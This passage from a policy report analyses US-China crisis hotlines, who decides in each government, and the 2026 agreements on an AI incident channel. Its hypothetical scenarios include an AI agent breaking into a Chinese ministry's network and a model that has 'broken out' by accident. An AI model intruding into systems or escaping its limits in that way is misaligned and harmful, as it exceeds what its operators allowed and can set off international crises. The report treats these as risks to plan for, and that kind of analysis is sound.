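Some Americans doubt that the danger was that great. A former senior official told The Washington Times (2021) that no intelligence had suggested China was preparing for an American attack, for example by moving forces. The readiness reports and the PLA's own request for a call count against that view. But the Chinese account depends largely on one anonymous source, and nobody can show that the calls prevented a war.

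### From the Taiwan visit to the balloon

American officials had made contact difficult before Nancy Pelosi went to Taiwan. Lloyd Austin became defence secretary in January 2021 but did not speak to a Chinese counterpart until April 2022. AP (2022) reported that he had spent months asking to speak to General Xu Qiliang, who outranked the defence minister, Wei Fenghe, before he requested a call with Wei.

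When Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing held military exercises around the island and fired missiles over it, according to PBS. Austin and Milley called their counterparts that week and got no answer, although the direct lines still existed, according to South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip*. On 5 August Beijing published *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), whose first three items cancelled military dialogues. Critics described leaving the calls unanswered as "shortsighted and reckless". China's defence ministry called the countermeasures a "necessary warning", according to China Daily, and blamed Washington for the tension. Austin and Wei spoke again in November, the same month Biden and Xi met and agreed to resume several dialogues.

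That contact lasted only until the next crisis. On Saturday 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon. Austin asked for a call within hours, but Wei declined. The following Thursday China's defence ministry said the atmosphere was wrong for a conversation and accused Washington of setting "a pernicious precedent". President Biden also asked many times to speak to Xi, according to Wilder. Yet the United States had also closed a channel shortly before the shootdown, by cancelling a visit to China by Secretary of State Antony Blinken.

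In August 2023 Mara Karlin, a senior Pentagon official, was still saying that the Chinese "have not been enthusiastic" about new channels (The Washington Times, 2023). The presidents ended the silence when they met at Woodside that November. The two countries' top officers spoke in December, and Austin talked to China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, the next April (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). The theatre commanders spoke in September 2024.

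No publicly known crisis has tested the channels since then. Contact between senior commanders lapsed again after the 2024 call and resumed only in September 2026, according to Militarnyi's *USA and China Resumed Command-Level Military Contacts After Two-Year Hiatus* (2026). The closest thing to a test came in spring 2026, when a false intelligence report almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship. There is no publicly known call to Beijing about it.

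### Three explanations for the silence

The table sets the waiting times beside the explanation that seems to fit each case best. The last column is a judgement.

| Crisis | Who tried to reach whom | Wait | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, May 1999 | Clinton to Jiang | About six days | Displeasure, and probably no agreed position at first |
| EP-3, April 2001 | US ambassador to the foreign ministry | About 12 hours | No agreed position |
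| Surveillance ship, March 2009 | US military to Chinese military | About 24 hours | Probably no agreed position |
| War scare, October 2020 | Milley to Li | Four days | Contact worked |
| War scare, January 2021 | PLA to Milley, after an earlier US request | Eight days from the PLA's request | Contact worked |
| Taiwan visit, August 2022 | Austin and Milley to their counterparts | About three months | Displeasure |
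| Balloon, February 2023 | Austin to Wei | More than ten months before top-level military talks | Displeasure |

#### Seatbelts for speeders

The record only partly supports the explanation that Beijing stays silent because it thinks guaranteed communication encourages risky American operations. If that were the reason, Beijing should be least willing to talk when such an operation has caused the crisis. The incidents of 2001, 2009 and 2016 fit that pattern. But Beijing also stayed silent after the Belgrade bombing, which happened thousands of kilometres from China, and after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In 2020, when Beijing feared American operations near its coast more than usual, it took Milley's call and later asked for another.

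Fortune reports a broader version of the argument, that Chinese leaders see a hotline as a means for Americans to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. That could apply to 1999 and 2023 as well. The aftermath of the EP-3 crisis would also have given them grounds for suspicion. Tang had demanded an end to the surveillance flights, but Washington got its crew back, paused the flights for a couple of months and then resumed them with fighters close by. The argument explains why Beijing resists any duty to answer, but it is less useful for explaining why a particular call went through or failed.

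#### No agreed position

David Sedney, the Pentagon official who negotiated the DTL, provides the best evidence that officials cannot speak before their leaders decide. He said Chinese staff answered American test calls and thanked callers for holiday greetings. But if the subject was sensitive, they promised to call back when their leadership was ready, and "nothing would happen". The agreement allows for delay, because it gives the receiving side at least 48 hours to respond.

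Before Chinese leaders reply in a crisis, they settle how it began, what line to take and what outcome they want, according to the Quincy Institute's 2026 manual, *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*. Americans tend to mistake the delay for hostility. They also tend to push for an early call between presidents, which can force the Chinese leader into a harder public position before he knows the facts. The manual is based partly on more than fifteen years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants.

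This explanation accounts well for the first hours and days of a crisis, especially in 2001, but it cannot account for ten months of silence. The defence ministry published its position five days after the balloon fell, and the silence still continued. Jiang's conversation with Yeltsin in 1999 is weaker evidence against the explanation, because China's leaders could talk to a sympathetic Moscow without deciding what they wanted from Washington.

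#### Displeasure

Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defence, told senators that China opens and closes channels to show how it feels about the United States. Beijing gave the same reason in 2022, when it listed its countermeasures, and in 2023, when it complained about the atmosphere.

But Beijing could hardly have been sending a deliberate signal on the first morning of the EP-3 crisis, when it did not know what had happened. Even at a later meeting, Chinese diplomats looked shocked as Prueher explained why the slow American aircraft could not have rammed a fighter. Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, suspected they had just realised that the PLA had deceived them. The events of winter 2020 also fit poorly with a simple version of this explanation. On 14 December the PLA refused to attend a maritime safety meeting, yet just over two weeks later it asked to speak to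 Milley. If Beijing skipped the routine meeting in protest, it was still willing to seek urgent contact with the US military.

The explanations seem to apply at different stages. Officials lack a position at first, and once they have one, their leaders may prolong the silence to make a point. The seatbelts argument explains why no rule stops them. Contact worked best when Beijing wanted reassurance, as in July 1999 and in the 2020 war scare. These are only a few cases, though, and much of the evidence about Chinese motives comes from Americans who were waiting for a response.

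### What this means for an AI channel

Faster equipment does not help if officials lack authority, so the leaders would have to decide beforehand what a duty officer may do alone, such as forwarding a warning to the nearest commander. AI incidents could worsen the problem of conflicting reports, because the operator, the software company and the network's defenders may each have a different account. The American team should therefore start with facts that the Chinese side can check for itself, such as the drone boat's position, speed and heading, and leave the cause for later, as happened in 2001.

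If silence is a way of showing displeasure, the channel needs protection from the next quarrel over Taiwan. Having civilian agencies run it may not be enough, because the countermeasures of August 2022 also suspended cooperation on illegal immigration and criminal cases, neither of which is a military matter. Freeman and McFarland recommend low-profile contacts that neither side gains much by cancelling. They cite the regular talks the two governments kept up in the 1950s, even while President Eisenhower was threatening China with nuclear weapons.

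The seatbelts argument also implies that Beijing will probably distrust a channel that lets the United States explain away stray drones while it sends more drones towards the Chinese coast. Limits on the drones themselves would answer part of that objection. For example, a rule that a drone boat must stop its engine when it loses contact with its operators would also reduce the number of emergencies.

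Recovering the boat could still take a long time. In the Quincy Institute's simulations, Chinese players let foreigners search for missing people but not recover vessels from waters China claims. Beijing also has no humanitarian reason to hurry when a boat has nobody on board.

Under any of the three explanations, the safest message is one that works without a reply. The American team could tell Beijing where the boat is and that it has malfunctioned, and radio the same information to the ship in its path. The ship's captain could then move out of the way, if his standing orders allow it. Officials in Washington would need to know in advance that hours of silence from Beijing are normal.

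## Who decides in a crisis in Washington and in Beijing?

President Trump and President Xi would each make the final decision in a serious AI emergency, and each would have fewer advisers than his system provides for. In Washington, the National Security Council has lost most of its policy staff since January 2025, and Marco Rubio runs it while also serving as secretary of state. In Beijing, five of the seven seats on the commission that commands the armed forces were empty in early November 2026. Neither government is publicly known to reserve a place for someone who understands AI systems.

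### How a report reaches the American president

When the drone boat leaves its area, its operators would normally call their fleet's operations centre, which informs the US Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii. That command reports to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which the Joint Staff runs day and night. Duty officers there inform the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They also call the White House Situation Room, a watch centre with secure meeting rooms under the West Wing, whose staff alert the national security adviser. If an event looks grave enough, a unit can skip levels and phone the Pentagon directly, so the president could hear about the boat within minutes. At that stage, the operators would know only where the boat is and that it no longer follows their commands.

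The National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947, is responsible for working out what to do. *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026) describes the four levels on which the council has worked since 1989. Curlee was its acting senior director for intelligence programmes until the White House dismissed her in April 2025.

1. An Interagency Policy Committee brings together officials of roughly assistant secretary rank from the departments concerned. A senior director from the council's staff chairs it, and it develops options.
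2. The Deputies Committee, under the deputy national security adviser, gives the lower committees their tasks and tests the options they produce.
3. The Principals Committee, under the national security adviser, consists of cabinet members. It takes some decisions itself and makes recommendations on the rest.
4. The president chairs the full council.

Of these bodies, the policy committee most resembles a crisis management team, while the Principals Committee and the full council are decision committees. In the drone boat case, all three would start work after a collision, when Washington had to decide what to tell Beijing and whether to send more ships.

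A warning of incoming missiles reaches the president by a shorter path. The National Military Command Center sets up a conference call in which senior commanders describe the warning and the options to him. He alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. He may ask for advice, but no law requires the defence secretary, the National Security Council or Congress to agree, and once he proves his identity with a code, the military sends his order to the crews. A land-based missile from China would take about half an hour to arrive, so he might have ten minutes or less to decide. If an AI system had helped to produce the warning, the officers on the call might be the last people who could question it.

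### The National Security Council since 2025

On 22 January 2025, the third day of Trump's second term, the White House told 160 career officials on loan to the National Security Council to clear their desks. In April it dismissed several senior directors, including the one for technology. On 1 May Trump removed the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, and his deputy, and dozens of staff followed. According to Curlee, the council had fewer than 50 policy experts by June, compared with 186 policy staff at the end of the Biden administration. A commentary carried by the radio station AM 590 The Answer puts the whole staff at around 150 after the May cuts, a figure that probably includes people who do not work on policy.

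The lower-level meetings also stopped. Early in 2025 the senior directors for China, Russia and the Middle East tried to restart them, but the White House chief of staff suspended them, and nobody could resume them without the personal approval of Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser. Curlee writes that regular coordination at assistant secretary level has never come back. Cabinet members still meet, but no regular White House team below them compares what the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA know. Such a team might catch a false intelligence report like the one about a Chinese ship in spring 2026.

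Miller's body, the Homeland Security Council, has taken on cyber issues as well as counterterrorism and immigration. A stray drone boat would therefore probably go to Rubio's council, while a break-in by an AI agent would probably go to Miller's. Under a presidential memorandum from January 2025, the two councils work together on topics their heads have agreed on in advance. If a boat strayed because somebody had hacked it, the incident would concern both councils, and officials might lose time deciding who was in charge.

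Curlee lost her job in these dismissals and has reason to judge them harshly, but Reuters describes the council in similar terms. Slattery, Pamuk and Landay (2026), in *White House to replace National Security Council’s Europe chief amid broader shake-up*, report that most of its staff have had no part in key decisions since Waltz left. It is less clear whether this makes decisions worse. A small circle can move fast and keep secrets, and Curlee concedes that the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026 was a tactical success. Her main counterexample is the war with Iran. The Joint Chiefs warned Trump beforehand that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, but no working system turned the warning into preparations, and she says the administration attacked without a clear plan for a closure.

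The council may now be recovering some of its influence under Rubio, who had been acting national security adviser since Waltz's removal. In late May 2026 one of the two deputy advisers left, and Mike Needham, a close Rubio aide from the State Department, became a deputy. Slattery (2026) reported in *White House national security official to depart administration* that another deputy, Andy Baker, was preparing to leave in August. On 22 September Trump made Rubio's appointment as adviser permanent. According to Martinez (2026) in *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor*, only Henry Kissinger had previously served as secretary of state and national security adviser at the same time.

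In a crisis with China, Rubio's double role has the advantage that the same official chairs the Principals Committee and speaks to foreign governments. The drawback is that the chair is supposed to be an honest broker among the departments, and Rubio leads one of them.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which combines the work of the American intelligence agencies, has also lost staff. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 its acting director removed about 50 staff within days and pushed out a deputy director.

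### How a report reaches Xi

China's top decision-making body is formally the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's inner leadership, which had seven members when the party last chose it in 2022. But according to the Quincy Institute's August 2026 manual, Xi would make every key decision in a serious crisis himself, after consulting the committee, his personal advisers and senior officers. He chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and gives its chairman the final say, and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which coordinates the ministries.

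The party created a National Security Commission in 2013, but it differs from the American council because it deals mainly with threats to the party's rule at home and does not draft options for a foreign crisis. For a long emergency, the party can also form a temporary leading group of officials from many ministries. It did this for Covid-19 on 25 January 2020, two days after closing off the city of Wuhan. Such a group might manage the aftermath of an AI emergency, but it would form too late to help in the first hours.

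Outside experts disagree about which Chinese body would act first. According to the manual, frontline forces report to one of five theatre commands, which reports to the military's Office for International Military Cooperation. That office then informs the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. The head of the commission's staff would probably take charge and decide whether to tell Xi.

An earlier account gives the military a larger role. Drew Holliday, an adviser in the US defence attaché's office in Beijing, wrote one of the 2022 conference papers collected in *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (Kamphausen, 2023). He expects the theatre commands to report to the Joint Staff Department, whose chief would take the reports to the Central Military Commission. An explanation from the American embassy would go to the Office for International Military Cooperation and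 reach the commission through the defence minister. The foreign ministry may still accept messages, but Holliday found no sign that it can pass them to the commission in the first hours of a crisis.

Both accounts may be right, because Holliday describes the hours after an unplanned military encounter, while the manual covers serious crises in general. According to the manual, outsiders have a poor understanding of the process. The American team should send the same explanation to the defence ministry and the foreign ministry, because if Holliday is right, a message sent only to the diplomats will not reach the people who decide what the Chinese ship should do.

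A stray boat might also be too sensitive for a junior officer to discuss with Americans, but too minor to bring to Xi until it had hit something. One well-informed Chinese contact cited in the manual said that Xi would probably become involved only if somebody had died or opened fire. Senior civilian leaders can probably watch live video from the scene today, which they could not do in 2001. Video would show them a fast boat approaching, but nothing about its software.

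#### The first 24 hours

Holliday argues that Beijing takes over decisions as soon as it receives a report. A retired senior PLA officer described to him a line "with only two nodes: national leadership and the commander on the scene". On the American side, authority stays spread among the ship, the fleet, the command in Hawaii and Washington. So Americans at several levels want information just when the PLA stops talking to them, a silence that has usually lasted 12 to 24 hours. If the American commander in Hawaii phoned China's Southern Theatre Command during those hours, he would reach an officer whom Beijing had bypassed.

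During the silence, Chinese leaders look for what Holliday calls the root cause. American investigators would point to a software fault, but Chinese leaders would more likely point to the US Navy's presence in waters that China claims, since without it no American boat could have gone astray there. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on technical evidence, because the US team could prove beyond doubt that the boat had malfunctioned and still not address the cause that mattered most to Beijing.

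Holliday also compiled a checklist of questions, mostly drawn from past crises, whose answers shape China's response. The table applies five of them to two AI emergencies, and the answers given are judgements.

| Question for Chinese leaders | Drone boat, before any collision | AI agent inside a Chinese ministry's network |
|---|---|---|
| Have Chinese citizens died? | No | Probably not |
| Is China's sovereignty at stake? | Yes, if China claims the water | Yes, in Beijing's view |
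| Does either side hold the other's people or property? | Not yet, though China could seize the boat | The agent may have copied Chinese data |
| What does the public know? | Nothing, until someone posts a video | Nothing, unless the ministry or the company reveals it |
| Is the event over? | No | Perhaps not, and nobody may be sure |

The last row shows how AI emergencies differ most from the Belgrade bombing and the EP-3 collision. Both of those events had ended before China's leaders learned of them, so twelve hours of deliberation did not make them worse. An AI agent could keep moving through a network while leaders deliberated for that long.

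### A military commission of two

The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022, and Xi has removed most of them since. Li Shangfu, then defence minister, lost his seat in 2023. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman, and Miao Hua, who had run the military's political work. Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department, then came under investigation. Beijing removed both from the state commission on 28 August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The party leadership expelled them from the party and the military on 21 September for serious violations of discipline and law, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

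General Zhang Shengmin is the only member left besides Xi. He also holds a post in the body that polices discipline in the armed forces. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that the party promoted him to the Politburo on 29 October. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reported that the party confirmed 33 expulsions the same day and that the other five seats were still vacant a week later.

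These removals affect both routes that Holliday described. In 2022 the chief of the Joint Staff and the defence minister were members of the commission and could report to it directly. Today neither post carries a seat. The departments still work and Xi can summon anyone, but an officer with news of a stray American boat now needs somebody else to bring it to the commission. The Americans have also lost a contact in Liu, whose video call with General Brown restarted military talks in December 2023.

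Further down the chain of command, Xi has put newly promoted generals in charge of key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers appear to fill many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). An officer awaiting confirmation has good reason to refer difficult decisions to superiors.

The Quincy Institute thinks that decisions have probably become somewhat quicker and better coordinated under Xi, because he has concentrated power and the system has learned from past crises. But it also thinks that the purges have left him with a smaller and less varied group of advisers who have little incentive to disagree with him. Officials may avoid leading talks with Washington, since a concession could later look like disloyalty. In an AI emergency, the danger from advisers' reluctance to disagree seems to outweigh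 the benefit of speed, because Xi could act quickly on a false warning from an AI system if nobody is willing to tell him it may be wrong.

### Habits on each side

American and Chinese leaders both tend to enter a crisis convinced that they are blameless and that the other side wants to gain from it. Military doctrine in both countries favours seizing the initiative, and each side tends to believe it can control escalation. The manual and the conference papers agree on much of this but differ on how far China would push.

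In Kamphausen's collection, David Santoro argues that Beijing's first aim in a crisis is to win and that it often expects to benefit from escalation short of nuclear war. Balazs Szanto examined ten crises for the same volume and found that China usually prefers to escalate first. The Quincy Institute describes a more cautious pattern, in which China generally matches what its opponent does and has often used force only after it believed the other side had done so first. Even under that pattern, a collision could lead China to use force, because Beijing could regard a US Navy boat ramming a Chinese ship as a first use of force, even if nobody ordered it.

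Public opinion could also push Beijing towards a harder response. Shuxian Luo's chapter on the 2012 standoff with the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, finds that Chinese leaders weighed anger at home against damage to their reputation abroad. They escalated when the anger looked serious and the damage to their reputation looked minor. Footage of injured Chinese sailors would make restraint harder within hours.

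American defence bodies supported both works. The Defense Intelligence Agency and Pacific Command funded the dialogues behind the manual, and a group at Indo-Pacific Command co-hosted the conference. The manual is the better guide to how Chinese players reason because Chinese scholars and retired officers took part in the dialogues. Its evidence is still limited, since players in a simulation do not risk their careers.

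The two sides also watch for different signals. Chinese leaders treat movements of US forces as the most credible sign of American intentions and may discount what diplomats tell them. American leaders tend to dismiss Chinese warnings as bluff unless forces move. Beijing would therefore check the message that the boat had malfunctioned against what the US Navy did next, and a destroyer hurrying to recover the boat could look like reinforcement. Beijing also regards white-hulled coast guard vessels as less provocative than grey-hulled warships, a distinction that Americans often ignore. In the example, a naval craft is heading for a white-hulled vessel, and Beijing may take that more seriously than Washington expects.

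Bad news reaches leaders slowly in both systems, for different reasons. Chinese officers delay or soften it because they fear punishment or want to hide a mistake. If the coast guard crew fired because their software had wrongly marked the boat as an attacker, they might well leave the software out of their report. Curlee argues that when nobody coordinates the departments in Washington, each falls back on its own preferences, and options disappear before the president sees them. She adds that career officials have seen what happens to colleagues who speak up. Both leaders now have small, close-knit teams, and groupthink is most likely in such teams when they are under time pressure, according to the manual.

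### Who could answer a question about the AI itself?

Leaders would need to know whether an AI system could have failed in the way the other side claims. The US civilian agency best placed to judge an advanced model is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. The department created it in June 2025 by reorganising the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, under voluntary agreements with AI companies. They could help explain why an AI agent had broken into a Chinese network. They would know far less about a drone boat's navigation than the navy engineers and the manufacturer who built it.

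CAISI has no publicly known role in crisis decisions. Its advice would have to go through the commerce secretary, who is not a statutory member of the National Security Council. The closest it comes to a formal role is in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended that federal security officers consult CAISI when they respond to incidents involving AI. Such consultation would help an agency repair its own network, but it would not bring CAISI's experts into a meeting about a Chinese ship.

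China spreads the same expertise over several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services and also serves as the office of a senior party commission on cyberspace, so it has more direct access to the leadership than CAISI does. A national computer emergency team tracks attacks on Chinese networks. Chinese research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, and it represents them in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. The association is a network of researchers with no publicly known power to investigate incidents.

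None of these bodies appears in the path Holliday traced to the Central Military Commission. He found that civilian and military institutions are linked only by working-level contacts for routine business. In a cyber emergency, the commission might therefore judge American intentions while the technicians who had read the network's logs reported to someone else. Adam Segal writes in Kamphausen's collection that China has many new tools for handling a cyber crisis at home, but that nobody knows how well they would work in a national one. Zi Yang's chapter reports that the PLA had made only limited progress in using AI for military decisions, which Yang blamed partly on Xi's influence on military institutions. Yang wrote before the rapid advances of the past few years, so Chinese officers may know these systems much better now.

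China's 2025 national emergency plan covers AI security incidents. The State Council, China's cabinet, directs the response to the most serious ones, so Chinese officials have a basis for mobilising ministries and local governments after an AI accident at home. The military would handle a clash with an American boat.

The United States relies mainly on general arrangements for cyber incidents. A 2016 presidential directive put the Justice Department in charge of investigating a major attack and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping the victims. The office it assigned to pool intelligence lost about 50 staff in June 2026. The directive covers attacks on American networks. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese ministry, the victims and most of the evidence would be in China, and US officials would first have to decide which department was in charge of the response.

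## What have the two governments agreed about AI, and what have they left open?

The United States and China have agreed to talk regularly about AI, to set up an AI incident channel, and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says the two presidents also want a human involved in every major military action. China's Foreign Ministry covered AI in only three sentences when it listed the results of the September 2026 summit. Neither government has publicly explained who will answer the channel or how serious an incident must be before somebody uses it.

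### One round of talks and a sentence on nuclear weapons

The official talks go back to the meeting between Biden and Xi at Woodside in November 2023. According to the White House summary, the leaders affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through talks between their governments. The summary gave no date for the talks and named nobody to lead them.

The first round took place six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, a technology envoy at the State Department, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The two delegations issued no joint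 statement, and the governments held no second round before Biden left office. When AI talks resumed in 2026, the Treasury led them for the United States.

Biden and Xi added one commitment when they met in Lima in November 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's own summary of the meeting included the same point. This is the clearest commitment on AI and weapons that both governments have put in writing, but it does little about AI-generated information, because a president could honor it and still launch missiles in response to an AI system's false report of an attack. The two leaders also did not agree on a way to check whether either side keeps the commitment.

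### Beijing in May, New York in September

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Even so, Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries.

Beijing's interest grew partly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model released to only a limited group of users, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in the Stanford University DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Chinese officials first treated the model's abilities as American hype, or as a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American firms would hold powerful hacking tools while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems stayed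 exposed. Lee thought this gave China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalating cyberattacks and crisis communication. Paul Triolo, another contributor, wanted Washington at least to consider giving China some protection through defensive uses of such models.

If Lee is right, a fear of hacking by advanced models prompted the AI incident channel, and officials may not have had stray boats or false intelligence reports in mind when they drafted its terms.

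On 20 September Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and might next meet in about two months. He also said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report of the meeting, is mostly about trade and ends with one sentence noting that the teams had also discussed AI.

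Twelve days before the meeting, three US agencies had formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless. The two sides still discussed an alert system, which suggests they can keep it separate from their commercial disputes, at least while their leaders want a successful summit.

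### The September texts, line by line

The White House published its account of the summit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry published its own the next day. The table compares the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

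| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
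| Channel | The countries agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | The countries agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | The term does not appear |

The two governments' sentences match so closely that officials must have worked from a common draft. But Washington treated the dialogue as already established, while Beijing said the two sides had agreed to establish it. In September, both governments described the channel as still to be set up.

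More importantly, both texts omit the limit that Bessent had mentioned five days earlier. He had proposed alerts for incidents that could threaten national security, but the agreed wording covers incidents of any kind. Chinese negotiators may have objected to the limit, or both sides may have put the question off. Read literally, the agreement would let either government report the drone boat as soon as it strayed.

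Chinese leaders have also stressed another danger, the misuse of AI. Xi told Trump during the visit that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi then listed joint prevention of misuse among the points the leaders had agreed. Misuse means deliberately doing harm with an AI system, as a criminal would by forging a video. The drone boat failed without anyone misusing it. A Chinese office set up to deal with misuse might expect tips about criminals and be unprepared for a warning about an American naval vessel.

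The two governments also disagree about whether the talks should lead to global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A month later Wang Yi said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). This dispute need not delay the incident channel, because the two governments can warn each other about accidents without agreeing on global rules. But it could delay the dialogue, and the same officials may be responsible for both.

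### Does "super intelligence" change what the channel covers?

The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". Trump says the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". On 29 September he signed an order making "super intelligence" the government's preferred term in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Elsewhere the word usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

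A channel for "SI incidents" would probably cover the same events as one for "AI incidents". Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that American officials use "SI" wherever they used to write "AI", and that the September order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

The word's usual meaning could give an official an excuse not to report an embarrassing fault. The official could argue that no superintelligent machine was involved, which would be true of a drone boat's navigation software. Confusion is also possible without bad faith. Giella found in December that some federal agencies were still using "AI", so an alert from Washington could contain either term, depending on who drafted it. One line in the channel's procedures stating that the two terms mean the same thing would solve both problems.

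Beijing does not seem to have adopted the name. The White House said Xi had agreed to it, but Wang Yi was still calling it AI in late October. This is a small matter, but it shows that one government's account of what the leaders agreed does not always match what the other does.

### What Bessent added in November

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan so far, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two countries had agreed to create a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue would help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping the technology subject to human judgment. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*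 (2026) reports these remarks and adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Exchanging testing practices could help a crisis team. If American and Chinese engineers knew how the other side checks a model for hacking ability, they could judge more quickly whether a claim that a model had broken out by accident was plausible. But the Foreign Ministry's September text does not mention testing. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, spoke at the same dinner, but 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), a Chinese-language report, quotes only his general calls for cooperation and for managing differences. For now, the exchange is best regarded as an American expectation.

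Bessent also narrowed the subject slightly. EconoTimes reports that he described a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its SI "models". That word fits a system like Mythos well, a navy boat less well, and a forged video hardly at all, because the government that spots the forgery may not know whose model produced it. An alert system limited to each side's own models would leave out much of what could start an AI emergency.

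Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm opening remarks, in which Trump talked about Iran, trade and American farmers. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI, which he described in more than one way. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, AsiaOne reports, he said both sides agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

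Bessent's first formula covers every military decision, while the others cover only major ones. Under the broad version, a Chinese ship's software could not fire on the drone boat unless a sailor approved it. The narrow version might allow the software to fire without approval, since shooting at one small boat is probably not a major operation. Both versions cover more than the Lima commitment, which applies only to nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", because a sailor who presses a button just because a screen prompts him to is still involved in the decision.

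The understanding would not have prevented the boat's malfunction either, because a human ordered the patrol and nobody decided that the boat should approach the Chinese ship.

Bessent is the only named source for the Shenzhen understanding. Wang Yi's statement on 23 October that AI's development should remain under human control is compatible with Bessent's account but cannot confirm it, because Wang was stating a general position four weeks before the summit and did not mention weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), a report from late November, notes that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Until both governments publish the same wording, as they did after Lima, American commanders should not count on their Chinese counterparts to follow Bessent's version.

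### Did the dialogue meet, and is the channel open?

The two governments are not publicly known to have held a separate round of the AI dialogue in November or to have announced that the channel has opened. As late as 17 November they had not announced a date for the round, according to EconoTimes. Officials may have met without publicity, or both governments may regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. A Yonhap news agency report carried by The Korea Times suggested in September that the reference to November meant the leaders' meeting, and Bessent said before the summit that it would "advance" the dialogue.

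If the exchange was the summit itself, it can't have settled much about the channel, because the presidents had only an hour and spent much of it on other subjects. That is too little time to work out message formats and duty rosters. Specialists could have done that work alongside the summit, but there is no public list of who attended such a session.

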